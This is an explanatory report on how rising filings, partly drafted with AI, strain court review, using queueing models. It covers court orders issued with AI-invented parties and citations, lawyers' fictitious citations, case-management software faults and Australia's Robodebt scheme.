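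Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes the same basic objection in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Tashea says nobody has shown that AI is producing lawsuits that would otherwise not exist, and self-represented filings also rose around the Great Recession, by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. The current rise is much larger, with filings in 2025 about 79% above the earlier average. AI has very probably contributed to it, but no one can say how much. Clerks have the same number of filings to process whatever the cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a rule about AI drafting would do little to reduce lawsuits that people file because an agency has stopped enforcing the law.

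It is also unclear whether the new cases are weaker. Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before and 63% after, settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and wins stayed below 1%. Cohen-Sasson compared AI-flagged complaints with others from the same period. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered. The flagged complaints contained about six legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in the rest. At those rates, a 5,000-word complaint has about 30 citations to check instead of 22, often in a case that the judge then dismisses.

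Georgetown Law objects to describing these litigants as a burden. The objection is fair if "burden" is meant as a judgment of the people, some of whom have good claims that no lawyer would take. But a good claim takes as long to read as a bad one, and the court has a fixed number of hours to read them all.

### When documents wait

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains how an office can cope with growth for years and then fall behind within weeks. Let the arrival rate λ be the average number of filings that arrive in a day, and the review rate μ be the average number that staff can check properly in a day. The simplest model treats the office as one reader who reads filings in the order they arrive, with random gaps between arrivals and random reading times.

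Write *W* for the average time between a filing's arrival and the end of its review, and *L* for the average number of filings in the office. A new filing finds *L* others ahead of it on average. Each of them takes 1/μ of a day, and so does the new one, which gives

*W = (L + 1) / μ*

Over a long period, the number of filings in the office equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, so *L = λW*. (If 90 filings arrive every day and each stays for two days, the office holds 180 at any moment.) Replacing *L* with *λW* and rearranging gives

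*W = 1 / (μ − λ)*

The wait therefore depends on the gap between the two rates. If an office can review 100 filings a day and 90 arrive, the average filing is finished in a tenth of a day, or 42 minutes of a seven-hour day. If 99 arrive, which is ten per cent more work, the average filing takes a whole day, ten times as long. At 110 the formula no longer applies, because the office never catches up. The backlog grows by ten filings a day, so after a year of 250 working days, 2,500 filings are waiting and a new one will not be finished for about 25 days.

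Spare capacity also determines how quickly an office clears a backlog. If a computer failure leaves 200 filings unread, an office that can read ten more filings a day than it receives will catch up in 20 days, while one that can read only one more will take 200. Real registries have several clerks, and filings vary in length and often arrive in bursts. These details change the exact figures, but delays still rise steeply as arrivals approach capacity.

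Delay does the most harm when a wrong order has already taken effect. If a worker's wages are being garnished under such an order, she keeps losing money while her motion to reopen the case waits behind other filings. Giving such motions priority would shorten the wait.

### When the deadline holds

Courts often cannot let the queue grow, because a rule sets a deadline or managers track the age of cases. If filings rise while staffing and deadlines stay the same, clerks have less time for each document. Suppose ten clerks each have 420 minutes a day for reading, or 4,200 minutes in total. With 100 filings a day, each filing gets 42 minutes. If filings rise by 158%, the increase Shah and Levy found in docket entries from self-represented cases, each of the 258 filings gets about 16 minutes.

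The number of errors this lets through depends on how much difference the extra minutes make. As an illustration only, assume that 5% of filings contain a serious error and that a clerk who reads for *t* minutes finds it with probability

*1 − exp(−t/20)*

In this formula, a clerk has a constant chance of about 5% per minute of noticing an error not yet found. The clerk finds 63% of errors within 20 minutes and 88% within 42, so errors are found fastest at the start.

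| Filings a day | Minutes for each | Errors that arrive | Errors the clerks catch | Errors they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 150 | 28 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 21 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 258 | 16 | 12.9 | 7.2 | 5.7 |

The volume has grown 2.6 times, but undetected errors have grown more than nine times, because there are 2.6 times as many errors to find and the clerks now miss 44% of them, up from 12%. The clerks also catch more errors, 7.2 a day, up from 4.4, so a court that judged its review by counting corrections would conclude that the review had improved.

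Better drafting could offset this, but to keep undetected errors at 0.6 a day with 258 filings, it would have to cut the share of filings with a serious error from 5% to about 0.5%. The result also depends on how hard the errors are to find. If they are harder to find, and the 20 in the formula becomes 60, clerks miss 2.5 a day at the lower volume (42 minutes per filing) and 9.8 at the higher volume (16 minutes). If they are easier to find, and the 20 becomes 5, clerks miss almost none at the lower volume and one every two days at the higher.

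No federal court has seen its whole workload grow by 158%. At the rougher estimate of 43%, the original assumptions give about 1.6 missed errors a day, still between two and three times as many as before.

There is some indirect evidence that courts are keeping to their timetables by spending less time reading. Shah and Levy calculated the share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, for each month of filing from 2015 to 2025, and the recent months look like those before the pandemic. Yet there were almost twice as many of these cases, each with more entries, and Congress has added few judges since 1990. Judges and clerks may have kept up by spending less time on each document, working longer hours or using better research tools, or much of the new material may have needed little attention. Docket records are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

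Some judges have openly refused to read everything. Law360 Pulse reports that Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota, dismissing a self-represented litigant's lawsuit, wrote that "a litigant cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them. The litigant at least knows what happened after a refusal like this, but wouldn't know if the judge had only skimmed the documents.

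Software could save readers some time. Nan Zhong, a Google manager who used AI to sue four universities after they rejected his son, told Law360 Pulse that it can pick out the relevant parts of hundreds of pages within seconds and find mistakes in the other side's filings. Invented citations are the most promising errors to check for this way, since a case either exists or does not. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. They then planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether five AI models could find them.

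The best results came from GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced, working as an agent that could take several steps to verify each excerpt. It found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. Together these figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct. For every 100 errors, it would find about 84 and raise about 123 false warnings that someone would have to look into. Newer models probably do better, but they would still need access to the commercial databases that hold many court decisions, and self-represented people and some courts may not be able to afford that access.

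Citation checks also miss the errors that take longest to find. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers in the Stanford study, told Focal News that generative AI might cite nothing false and still make an argument that a court should not rely on. A clerk can find out in a minute or two that a cited case does not exist, but has to read a real case to notice that it does not support the argument.

### When delay creates more work

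People who hear nothing often try again, and each new attempt joins the queue that caused the delay. The queue formula does not account for this, because it treats the arrival rate as constant however long people wait. A food-assistance programme in Missouri shows how much repeat attempts can add to a queue.

People who apply to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, must complete an interview within 30 days. Missouri told applicants to phone a call centre for the interview instead of scheduling one. Some called ten to twenty times without getting through. In the interview-only queue, callers hung up on 32% of calls. About half of the state's denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge held that the state had violated procedural due process by denying people benefits "not based on the merits of their application"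 but because they had not managed to get an interview.

Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, believe the Missouri ruling was the first to find such a violation in how an operation ran. They contrast it with *Barry v. Lyon*, in which a computer match had added an unlawful condition for receiving benefits and the agency could fix the fault by removing the match. Missouri's denials came from too many calls and too few people to answer them, so there was no wrong rule to remove.

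The researchers built a queueing model from call records that the state disclosed in the case. Callers in the model can give up for good, try again within hours or try again days later. Those who get through may have to call back with more documents, and people who receive benefits must renew them every six months. The state's records do not identify repeat callers, so the model estimates how many calls came from new applicants.

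| Call centre | Staff | All calls a day | Estimated calls from new applicants | Average wait, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 228 | 145 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 52 | 2,932 | 623 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 72 | 2,397 | 700 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 51 | 712 | 165 | 1.8 |

At the second centre, a call took about 22 minutes, so 52 staff working nine hours could answer around 1,280 calls a day. That is twice the estimated number of new applicants, but the centre received nearly 3,000 calls. A little algebra shows how retries build up. If a fraction *a* of calls fail and a fraction *r* of those callers try again, the total number of calls *T* equals the new calls plus *raT*, so

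*T = λ / (1 − ra)*

When 57% of calls fail, as at the busiest centres, and 90% of those callers try again, the total number of calls is just over twice the number of new calls. As the total grows, a larger fraction of calls fail, which leads to more repeat calls. Follow-up calls and renewals account for the rest.

The estimates for individual centres deserve caution. The fourth centre received more than four calls for each new applicant, even though people waited less than two minutes. Congestion can't explain that, so either many of the calls were renewals and follow-ups, or the model, which assumes an overloaded centre, fits this one badly.

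Erlang-A, the standard staffing formula for call centres, treats everyone who hangs up as gone for good, so frustrated callers appear to relieve the queue. To keep the average wait below a minute at the second centre, Erlang-A gives a figure of 125 staff, while Daw and colleagues, who allow for callers returning, put it at 194. At the third centre the figures are 203 and 217, and at the fourth they are the same. The staffing error from ignoring repeat calls therefore varies widely between centres.

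Changing how calls are handled can reduce the number of extra staff needed. In the model of the second centre, adding 50 people and halving the length of calls would do as much as adding the 150 or more people the state thought it needed. Raising the share of calls that settle the caller's business always reduces repeat calls in the model. Faster calls can sometimes increase them, because more people get far enough for a caseworker to ask them for another document. A court that gives a confused litigant a five-minute answer may have to do so three times, which would take longer than giving one clear answer in ten minutes.

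### How far a call centre resembles a court

Courts share several of these conditions. Their staff is limited, people cannot take their case to a competitor, and missing a deadline can decide the result. A litigant who hears nothing may phone the registry, file the same motion again or ask the judge to hurry, and each of these takes staff away from the documents already waiting. With AI, producing another filing takes almost no effort. An Ohio defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse that a self-represented opponent had filed five or six very long amended complaints, probably with AI help. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case, although the lawyer thought the plaintiff could have recovered something with proper representation.

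Missed errors also create more work. In the earlier example with 258 filings, the clerks miss 5.7 errors a day. Suppose half of these lead to a request for correction, and each request takes the same clerks two hours. Corrections then use about 340 of their 4,200 minutes a day, which cuts the time for each new filing from 16 minutes to 15. With less time per filing, they miss 6.1 errors a day, which leads to still more requests. The effect is modest at these figures but grows as corrections take longer.

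Courts differ from SNAP call centres in important ways, though. Daw and colleagues point out that a court case can stay open for a long time, while a SNAP applicant has 30 days, so delay alone ends fewer court cases. A judge can also order a party to stop filing, but a call centre cannot order a hungry person to stop calling. In contested cases, the opposing party is also looking for mistakes.

Unlike SNAP callers, who try again, most debt defendants never respond. Each default closes a case with little work for the court, much as a caller who hangs up shortens the queue in the Erlang-A model. Self-reinforcing congestion is therefore more likely in contested cases with persistent litigants. In debt cases, a court can have short queues and good statistics even when many defendants are never heard.

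The federal figures do not yet show this kind of feedback, in which delay leads to more filings. Self-represented cases have 38% more early entries but take no longer to finish, so delay probably did not cause the extra filings. Easier drafting is a better explanation. If feedback began, cases would slow down first and then gain entries.

*Holmes* is also limited as a precedent for courts. It is one trial judge's ruling about an agency that administers a benefit under federal law, and it sets no limit on wait times or the rate of failed calls. Los Angeles had a procedural denial rate of about 30% in 2018 and 2019, and it is unclear which figures would lead another judge to find a violation.

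Courts also choose the order in which they take cases, and Freund and Weng have analysed how that order affects fairness and efficiency in immigration courts. When more cases arrive than a court can decide, changing the order will not clear the backlog, but it does determine who waits. Taking the oldest case first makes everyone wait a long time. Taking the newest first gives recent arrivals a quick answer but may leave the oldest cases undecided for years. Some parties gain from delay. Someone facing deportation may prefer a hearing in four years to one next month, and a company that owes money keeps it until judgment. Such parties have a reason to add to the queue, and drafting software lets them do so at almost no cost.

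## What happened when wrong orders and records took effect before anyone checked them?

Queueing models can estimate how many errors get past a busy court, but they can't show what happens once those errors take effect. A few recent cases are documented well enough to trace an error from the draft to the correction. In two of them, on 23 July 2025, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey each withdrew a decision containing invented material, a day after lawyers had complained about it.

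### A restraining order with invented parties

In June 2025, teachers, professors, students and parents filed *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* to challenge House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. A school that breaks the law can lose its state funding. To block parts of the law before the school year started, the plaintiffs asked first for a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts 14 days and at most 28, and then for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case is decided. Judge Henry Wingate heard both sides on 24 June and issued the restraining order on Sunday, 20 July.

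The order listed 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs, though they had never joined the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). They included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The order also listed two state officials whom nobody had sued. It quoted four phrases as part of the law, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it. It cited sworn declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist. It also stated, without evidence, that three universities or colleges had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law.

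Most of these errors would have taken minutes to find. A law clerk could have compared the list of parties with the complaint, searched the statute for the four phrases and looked for the declarations on the docket, all without any legal judgment. In a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office, Judge Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, to compile public information from the docket. An early draft then went onto the docket without the usual rounds of review in chambers, which include citation-checking software. Wingate did not say who posted the draft or whether he had read it. He mentioned "a very busy docket" but blamed a lapse in oversight, so the case is better evidence of what happens when a court skips a check than when the checkers are overloaded.

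| Date | Days since the first order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2025 | 0 | The restraining order takes effect |
| 22 July | 2 | The state asks the judge to clarify or correct it |
| 23 July | 3 | The judge replaces it and removes the original from public view |
| 1 August | 12 | The judge extends the restraining order; an order of the same day calls the errors "clerical" |
| 5–6 August | 16–17 | Both sides appear at a hearing on the injunction |
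| 18 August | 29 | The judge grants a statewide preliminary injunction |
| 21 October | 93 | Wingate discloses the use of AI, after a senator's inquiry |
| 21 August 2026 | 397 | The appeal court tells the lawyers to prepare to argue whether a new judge should take over |
| 31 August 2026 | 407 | The appeal court hears the case |
| 22 October 2026 | 459 | The appeal court vacates the injunction and reassigns the case |

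### What the correction missed

Chambers review should have caught the errors. Instead, lawyers on both sides noticed them, and the state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs before filing its motion, according to Corder (2025), in *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law*. The plaintiffs' cooperation helped, since they had won the order and had the most to lose if it did not stand. Two days is about as fast as an opponent can get an order corrected, but the conditions were good. The state had a staff of lawyers who had been at the June hearing and knew whom the plaintiffs had sued and what the law said.

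The replacement order kept one error, a citation to *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent decision attributed to the federal appeal court for the Fourth Circuit. According to Corder's summary, the state's motion complained about the parties, the allegations, the quotations and the declarations. It seems that chambers fixed what the motion had pointed out and didn't recheck the rest. A party can see at once that a named plaintiff isn't part of its case, but it has to look up an unfamiliar precedent to learn that it is invented. Robinson notes that the news outlet Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that same month, but no rule obliges a judge to answer a news story.

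The citation mattered beyond the restraining order. U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order* (2025), which granted the August injunction, "generally incorporates by reference" the restraining order's analysis. Reasoning from an order meant to last for weeks thus helped support one that lasted 14 months. Judge Wingate noted in the injunction that he had "revised and corrected" the earlier order on 23 July, but he did not explain what had been wrong with it.

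The August order also contains more familiar errors. It dates a 2014 appeal decision to 1998, and it puts a 1968 Supreme Court case in volume 591 of the official reports instead of volume 391. These are roughly what lawyers mean by clerical mistakes, since both cases are real and a reader can still find them by name.

Wingate also called the July errors "clerical", later explaining that he meant a failure to confirm certain facts, as opposed to an error in the core legal reasoning or the result. That is much broader than the usual meaning. Correcting a clerical error makes the text match what the judge decided, and no decision about these plaintiffs could have included four witnesses who were not in the case. The invented material was also relevant to one of the four factors for a restraining order, whether the plaintiffs will suffer irreparable harm without it, because a claim that three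 institutions had already cancelled programmes is evidence of such harm.

### Taking the original off the docket

The replacement carried the original's date, 20 July, although the judge issued it on 23 July. Dates on orders matter because time limits, such as the 14 days for a restraining order, run from them. The appeal court also criticised the swap as unexplained. Wingate maintained that the docket was accurate, because a text entry of 23 July granted the state's motion and the entry for 20 July recorded the replacement. Both descriptions can be true, since the docket showed that one document had replaced another but not why, and readers could no longer open the first one.

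The state asked the judge to restore the original order, marked as superseded. He refused, saying that people might cite it in later cases, especially litigants without lawyers. Judge Julien Neals, who withdrew the New Jersey decision, gave the same reason. The concern is fair because litigants without lawyers may not know how to check whether an order still stands, but the label the state requested would address most of it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* records that the committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, called on both judges to restore their original orders so that the history would be visible.

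Removal also makes an appeal harder, because appeal judges work from the record. They could read the original Mississippi order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and they wrote that they were "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have the exhibit. The clerk's office kept a copy under its retention rules, but out of public view. A litigant without a lawyer might never have thought to save the first version, and would then have had trouble proving what it contained.

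### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

The state appealed the injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the court's clerk wrote to tell the lawyers to be ready to argue whether the AI errors called for a different judge. At the hearing, Rob McDuff, for the plaintiffs, agreed that the errors were serious but added that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order. The state's lawyer wanted a new judge.

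On 22 October the panel vacated the injunction, sent the case back and told the chief judge of the district to assign another judge. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion, which Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined, called the proceedings "a botch job" and the errors "extraordinarily grave". Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph, which contained the panel's orders, so only two of the three judges endorsed the harshest language.

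Appeal courts rarely take a case away from a trial judge. The Fifth Circuit uses two tests to decide whether to do so. Under one, it considers whether the judge could set earlier views aside, whether a new judge would protect the appearance of justice, and whether the repeated work would be out of proportion to the gain. Under the other, it considers whether a reasonable observer might doubt the judge's impartiality. Arrington reports that the panel found both tests satisfied. The errors began as a failure to check facts but eventually raised a question about the judge's impartiality, partly because of how he had handled the correction.

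The panel gave the next judge about ten pages of instructions on how to read the law, but it did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it fined nobody. Under the panel's reading, for example, the law does not apply to scholarly work or student groups. The panel also rejected the plaintiffs' fear that the law would ban teaching about Martin Luther King or the Fourteenth Amendment. Reports differ on when the state can start enforcing the blocked sections. Arrington writes that the state can enforce them again while the case proceeds. ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the plaintiffs, who expects the law to take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or after the court denies a request. The lawyer's account matches the usual federal rule, under which an appeals court's judgment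 binds the trial court only once that period is over.

### Did the invented material change the result?

McDuff was probably right that Wingate would have blocked the law anyway. The corrected order reached the same result without the invented parties. The injunction came after two days of hearings at which three witnesses testified, none of them called by the state. The injunction's main reasons, that the law is vague and favours some viewpoints over others, don't depend on anyone's declaration.

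The appeal court also had objections unrelated to AI. Robinson reports that the majority thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, so the injunction might have been overturned even if every name and quotation in the July order had been right. Accounts that say an AI error overturned the injunction therefore overstate the error's role. The errors were much more closely connected to the change of judge.

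Even if the outcome would have been the same, procedural fairness requires a decision to rest on the evidence and to give reasons. For three days, the stated reasons for stopping the state from enforcing its own law included testimony from people who may not exist. Issuing an accurate order three days later repairs most of that harm, but it doesn't restore readers' confidence that the written reasons are the judge's own. Wingate's refusal to explain made this worse. He disclosed the use of AI only after 93 days, and only because a senator had asked.

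The larger harms came later, and which side bears them depends on whether the law is valid, which no court has decided. If it is valid, Mississippi lost about 14 months of enforcement. If it isn't, teachers and students stand to lose their protection while a new judge learns the case, partly because of mistakes they had helped to report. A quick appeal is the usual safeguard against a wrong injunction, but this appeal took more than a year.

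### The New Jersey opinion

In the suit *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation*, investors accuse a drug company of misleading them, and the company asked Judge Neals to dismiss the case. His opinion of 30 June 2025 cited sources for two statements it attributed to the company and one of its executives, but neither statement appears in those sources. One was that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". The opinion also attributed quotations to real decisions that do not contain them, and described courts as having refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. Grassley (2025) lists these errors in a letter to the judge, drawing on a letter that the company's lawyers sent to the court on 22 July.

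The two invented statements were worse than a wrong name would have been, because a case about misleading investors is a dispute over what the company told them. Also, at this early stage, a judge is supposed to take the facts from the plaintiffs' complaint and ask whether they would amount to fraud if true. An invented quotation therefore strengthens the complaint with an accusation the plaintiffs never made.

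Again, chambers should have caught the errors and the losing side did, this time after 22 days. Neals (2025) told the courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research, against both the chambers' policy and the school's, and that the draft went onto the docket by mistake before anyone reviewed it. So there was already a ban on AI in these chambers, communicated by word of mouth, and it did not help. (Both judges have since changed how their chambers work.)

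The judge removed the opinion the next day and issued a new one on 19 August, which again let the suit go ahead. Neals described this as "swiftly avoiding any irreparable harm". That seems fair about the result, since a refusal to dismiss is not a final decision and CorMedix could keep defending itself. But the company went seven weeks without a reliable answer to its motion and paid lawyers to find the court's errors.

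The August opinion did mention the withdrawn one, although Senator Grassley complained that it did not. Neals points to a footnote in which the court acknowledged that it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. The footnote does not mention false quotations or AI, so a reader would take it for a harmless file mix-up. Still, the judge in Mississippi told the parties less at the time.

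Both explanations warrant some caution. The letters from Wingate and Neals are dated one day apart and describe the lapse in nearly the same sentences, including that the draft "should have never been docketed". The judges may have used a common template or adviser. Each letter is also a judge's own account of events in chambers, and the Fifth Circuit relied on Wingate's to explain how the Mississippi errors arose.

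### When the lawyers are the source of the error

In Mississippi and New Jersey, the error began inside the court, so the lawyers could catch it. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the error seems to have begun with a lawyer, and the court missed it. A husband had obtained a divorce after giving notice by publication, which usually means a newspaper announcement. The wife, Nimat Shahid, asked the trial court to reopen the case because this notice was improper. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

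In its ruling of 30 June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals said that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had apparently prepared that order. If so, the winning side wrote the court's reasons, as it does when American judges sign proposed findings word for word, which they sometimes do. The judge and the wife's lawyer could both have looked up the cases before the order took effect, but each had a reason to leave it to someone else. A judge may assume that the opponent will object to anything false in a draft, and an opponent who has already lost may save the effort for the appeal.

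Shahid argued on appeal that the order was void because the cases it relied on were fictitious. Her husband's brief did not answer this argument and cited more cases. The appeal judges found that 11 of the brief's 15 citations were to cases that were either invented or irrelevant, including one cited to support a request that Shahid pay her husband's legal fees. The court vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500. It said the cases were possibly AI hallucinations but did not establish how they came to be cited.

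The first harm in this case was to the motion to reopen, which protects people who have missed every other safeguard. The court relied on invented law to deny Shahid's motion, and she had to appeal to get a proper hearing on whether she had ever been properly notified. Many people who lose such a motion can't pay for an appeal, so an order like hers would stand.

In June 2026, in another Mississippi case, lawyers on both sides filed papers containing AI errors, so neither side could be relied on to catch the other's. A lawyer who does not verify the citations in their own brief is unlikely to verify the opponent's. A lawyer who notices an opponent's false citation but is unsure of their own also has a reason not to mention it.

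Cases in which neither lawyer checks the citations could quickly become common. Suppose 5% of lawyers never check citations, and that opposing lawyers are careless independently of each other. Then in one case in 400 (0.05 × 0.05), only the judge is checking. If the careless share rises to 20%, it is one case in 25, so four times as many careless lawyers produce 16 times as many such cases. These percentages are invented, but the share of cases that neither lawyer checks rises with the square of the share of careless lawyers, so a court can't infer from a modest rise in bad filings that these cases have risen only modestly.

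### Arrests and releases that follow from a record

All of these errors took effect through an order that a judge was supposed to have decided on. But many court records have consequences without any new decision. When a judge recalls an arrest warrant, someone has to mark the recall in a database. Until that happens, a police officer who checks a driver's name sees what appears to be a valid warrant and arrests the driver. Similarly, a jail holds a person until its own system shows that the court has ordered release, even if the judge announced it in open court that morning.

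Slow data entry can cause wrongful arrests even if every entry was correct when it was made. If a court recalls 40 warrants a day and takes five days to record each recall, 200 recalled warrants still appear active at any given time. The person under arrest is the one who can spot the error, and has to persuade an officer that the computer record is wrong.

People in three places have made complaints of this kind about Odyssey, case-management software that the Texas company Tyler Technologies sells to courts across the United States. Alameda County, California, replaced a decades-old system with Odyssey in August 2016. Within months the county's public defender, Brendon Woods, had filed about 2,000 motions over the court's records, arguing that clients had suffered wrongful arrests, extra days in jail and, in some cases, wrongful registration as sex offenders. Much of the complaint was that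 clerks needed more steps than before to record the result of a hearing, so they fell behind and the records that police relied on went out of date. If so, the software may have worked as its designers intended and still led to wrong records.

Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis, switched to new court and jail systems in November 2016. A class action accused the county and its suppliers of keeping people in jail after they should have been released, because the new systems did not exchange information properly. The allegation mainly concerns the decision to switch before the parts worked together. The case settled in 2021 for $4.9 million. The size of the settlement suggests that the defendants took the claims seriously, but it does not establish which component failed or who was at fault.

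North Carolina began using Tyler's software, under the name eCourts, in four counties in February 2023. By May, a federal class action had named Tyler and the Wake County sheriff among the defendants. The plaintiffs allege that police arrested people on warrants that were no longer valid, sometimes more than once on the same warrant, and that jails kept people after they had met the conditions for release. The state's court administration said early on that it had not substantiated any claim that eCourts had caused a wrongful arrest or detention.

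That denial concerns only the cause. Someone may well have spent an unlawful night in jail even if the software worked correctly. Suppose a clerk was late to record that a judge had recalled a warrant, the court system passed the update on overnight, and the jail's staff did not check again until morning. The clerk's office can call it an integration problem, the vendor can call it user error, and the sheriff can point out that deputies acted on the record they had. The person jailed can show that the arrest was unlawful with just the dates of the recall and the arrest. To win against the vendor, though, the plaintiffs would need to trace particular arrests to particular defects, and the defendants control the logs that contain most of the evidence.

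In all three places, comparing the judge's order with the database record should have caught the errors. In practice, defence lawyers and their clients reported them. The first harm was time in custody, which no later correction can give back, whereas a debtor can recover garnished wages.

### Evidence that judges could not see

A document missing from a court file may be harder to notice than a wrong warrant, which comes to light when the police arrive. In August 2025 the BBC reported on a leaked internal review of software that HM Courts & Tribunals Service, which runs the courts of England and Wales, uses for civil, family and tribunal cases. A fault had hidden some information, including medical records and other evidence, so a judge could decide a case without knowing that part of the file was missing. The tribunal that hears appeals over social security benefits and child support seems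 to have been the worst affected.

This was a software fault, since the staff had entered the documents and the program failed to show them. The usual safeguards do little to catch such a fault. The claimant knows that she sent her doctor's report but can't see the judge's screen, and the judge sees a file that looks complete. If the claimant loses, she will naturally conclude that the judge found the report unconvincing, and an appeal on that basis would probably fail. A hearing offers the best chance of finding the fault, because the claimant may mention the report and the judge may reply that there isn't one.

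The extent of the harm caused by the fault is disputed. The courts service accepted that there were technical problems but said its investigation had found no evidence that they affected the outcome of any case. According to the BBC, the review identified 609 cases with potential problems, looked further into 109 of them, and judged the possible impact significant in one. If the 109 were chosen at random, the other 500 would contain about four or five more such cases. If staff chose the most worrying cases first, there might be none, and if they chose the easiest, there might be many. The finding is therefore weak reassurance, because the review did not look further into about four-fifths of the suspect cases. The people best placed to know whether any claimant lost benefits because of the fault were never told to check, and nobody has shown that one did.

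## Can case-by-case review correct a fault repeated in thousands of cases?

An appeal corrects one person's result, which does little about a repeated fault, a single defect that produces the same error in many cases. If the fault affects *N* cases and a share *a* of the people appeal and win, then

*N(1 − a)*

cases stay wrong unless somebody connects the rulings and goes back to the others. *N* also keeps growing for as long as the faulty program runs.

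Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system show how large that remainder can be. Both belonged to benefits agencies rather than courts. Appeal tribunals reviewed the agencies' decisions and usually found for the people who appealed, but this did not stop the fault.

### How Robodebt turned annual pay into debts

Many Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings, while employers report pay to the tax office, often as one figure for a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that the department spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's true income. Kyrou, a judge, was then president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard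 appeals against the resulting debts.

Suppose a student earns $1,300 a fortnight for 12 fortnights, then studies for the other 14, earns nothing and claims benefits. The program averages her yearly pay of $15,600 to $600 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 (an invented rule, but typical in form), it calculates that she was overpaid $225 in each of the 14 fortnights. She is billed $3,150, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

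When the figures disagreed, the department asked the recipient to explain. If she did not reply, or her explanation was not accepted, the department assumed an overpayment and added a 10% "recovery fee". It then began to collect the money by cutting her benefits, taking her tax refund or sending debt collectors. Under the earlier system, officers had investigated the largest discrepancies by hand and often asked the employer for details. The new system relied on the recipient to respond, much as default judgment relies on the defendant to respond. In the 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

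The department had warnings before it started. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the law required it to use actual fortnightly income. An internal analysis that year found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff worked out manually. Some of those people did owe money, but averaging rarely gave the right amount.

### What the tribunal decided

In March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, heard one of these appeals. He asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department skipped two of the questions in its written submissions and sent nobody to the hearing. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and directed the department to recalculate from fortnightly pay records. He ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times.

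Other members reached similar conclusions. Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the members who accepted it had not considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful. People with the same kind of debt could therefore win or lose depending on who heard the appeal.

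A government minister put the number of victims at 433,000, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’: Civil and criminal prosecutions in Robodebt fallout* (2023). If each of the 431 decisions corrected one person's debt, the share corrected, *a*, is 0.1%, and about 432,600 people still had a wrong debt. The true share is uncertain because the department also corrected some debts through internal reviews. But even if ten times as many people had won, 99% of victims would still have had one.

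More appeals would not have solved the problem either. The head of the department's appeals branch told the Commission that the tribunal made about 13,000 decisions a year. At that rate, deciding each victim's case separately would have taken 33 years.

### Why the rulings did not stop the scheme

The tribunal heard first appeals in private and did not publish the decisions. If either side appealed again, the second decision was usually published. The department never appealed a Robodebt ruling that went against it. In May 2018 one of its lawyers advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

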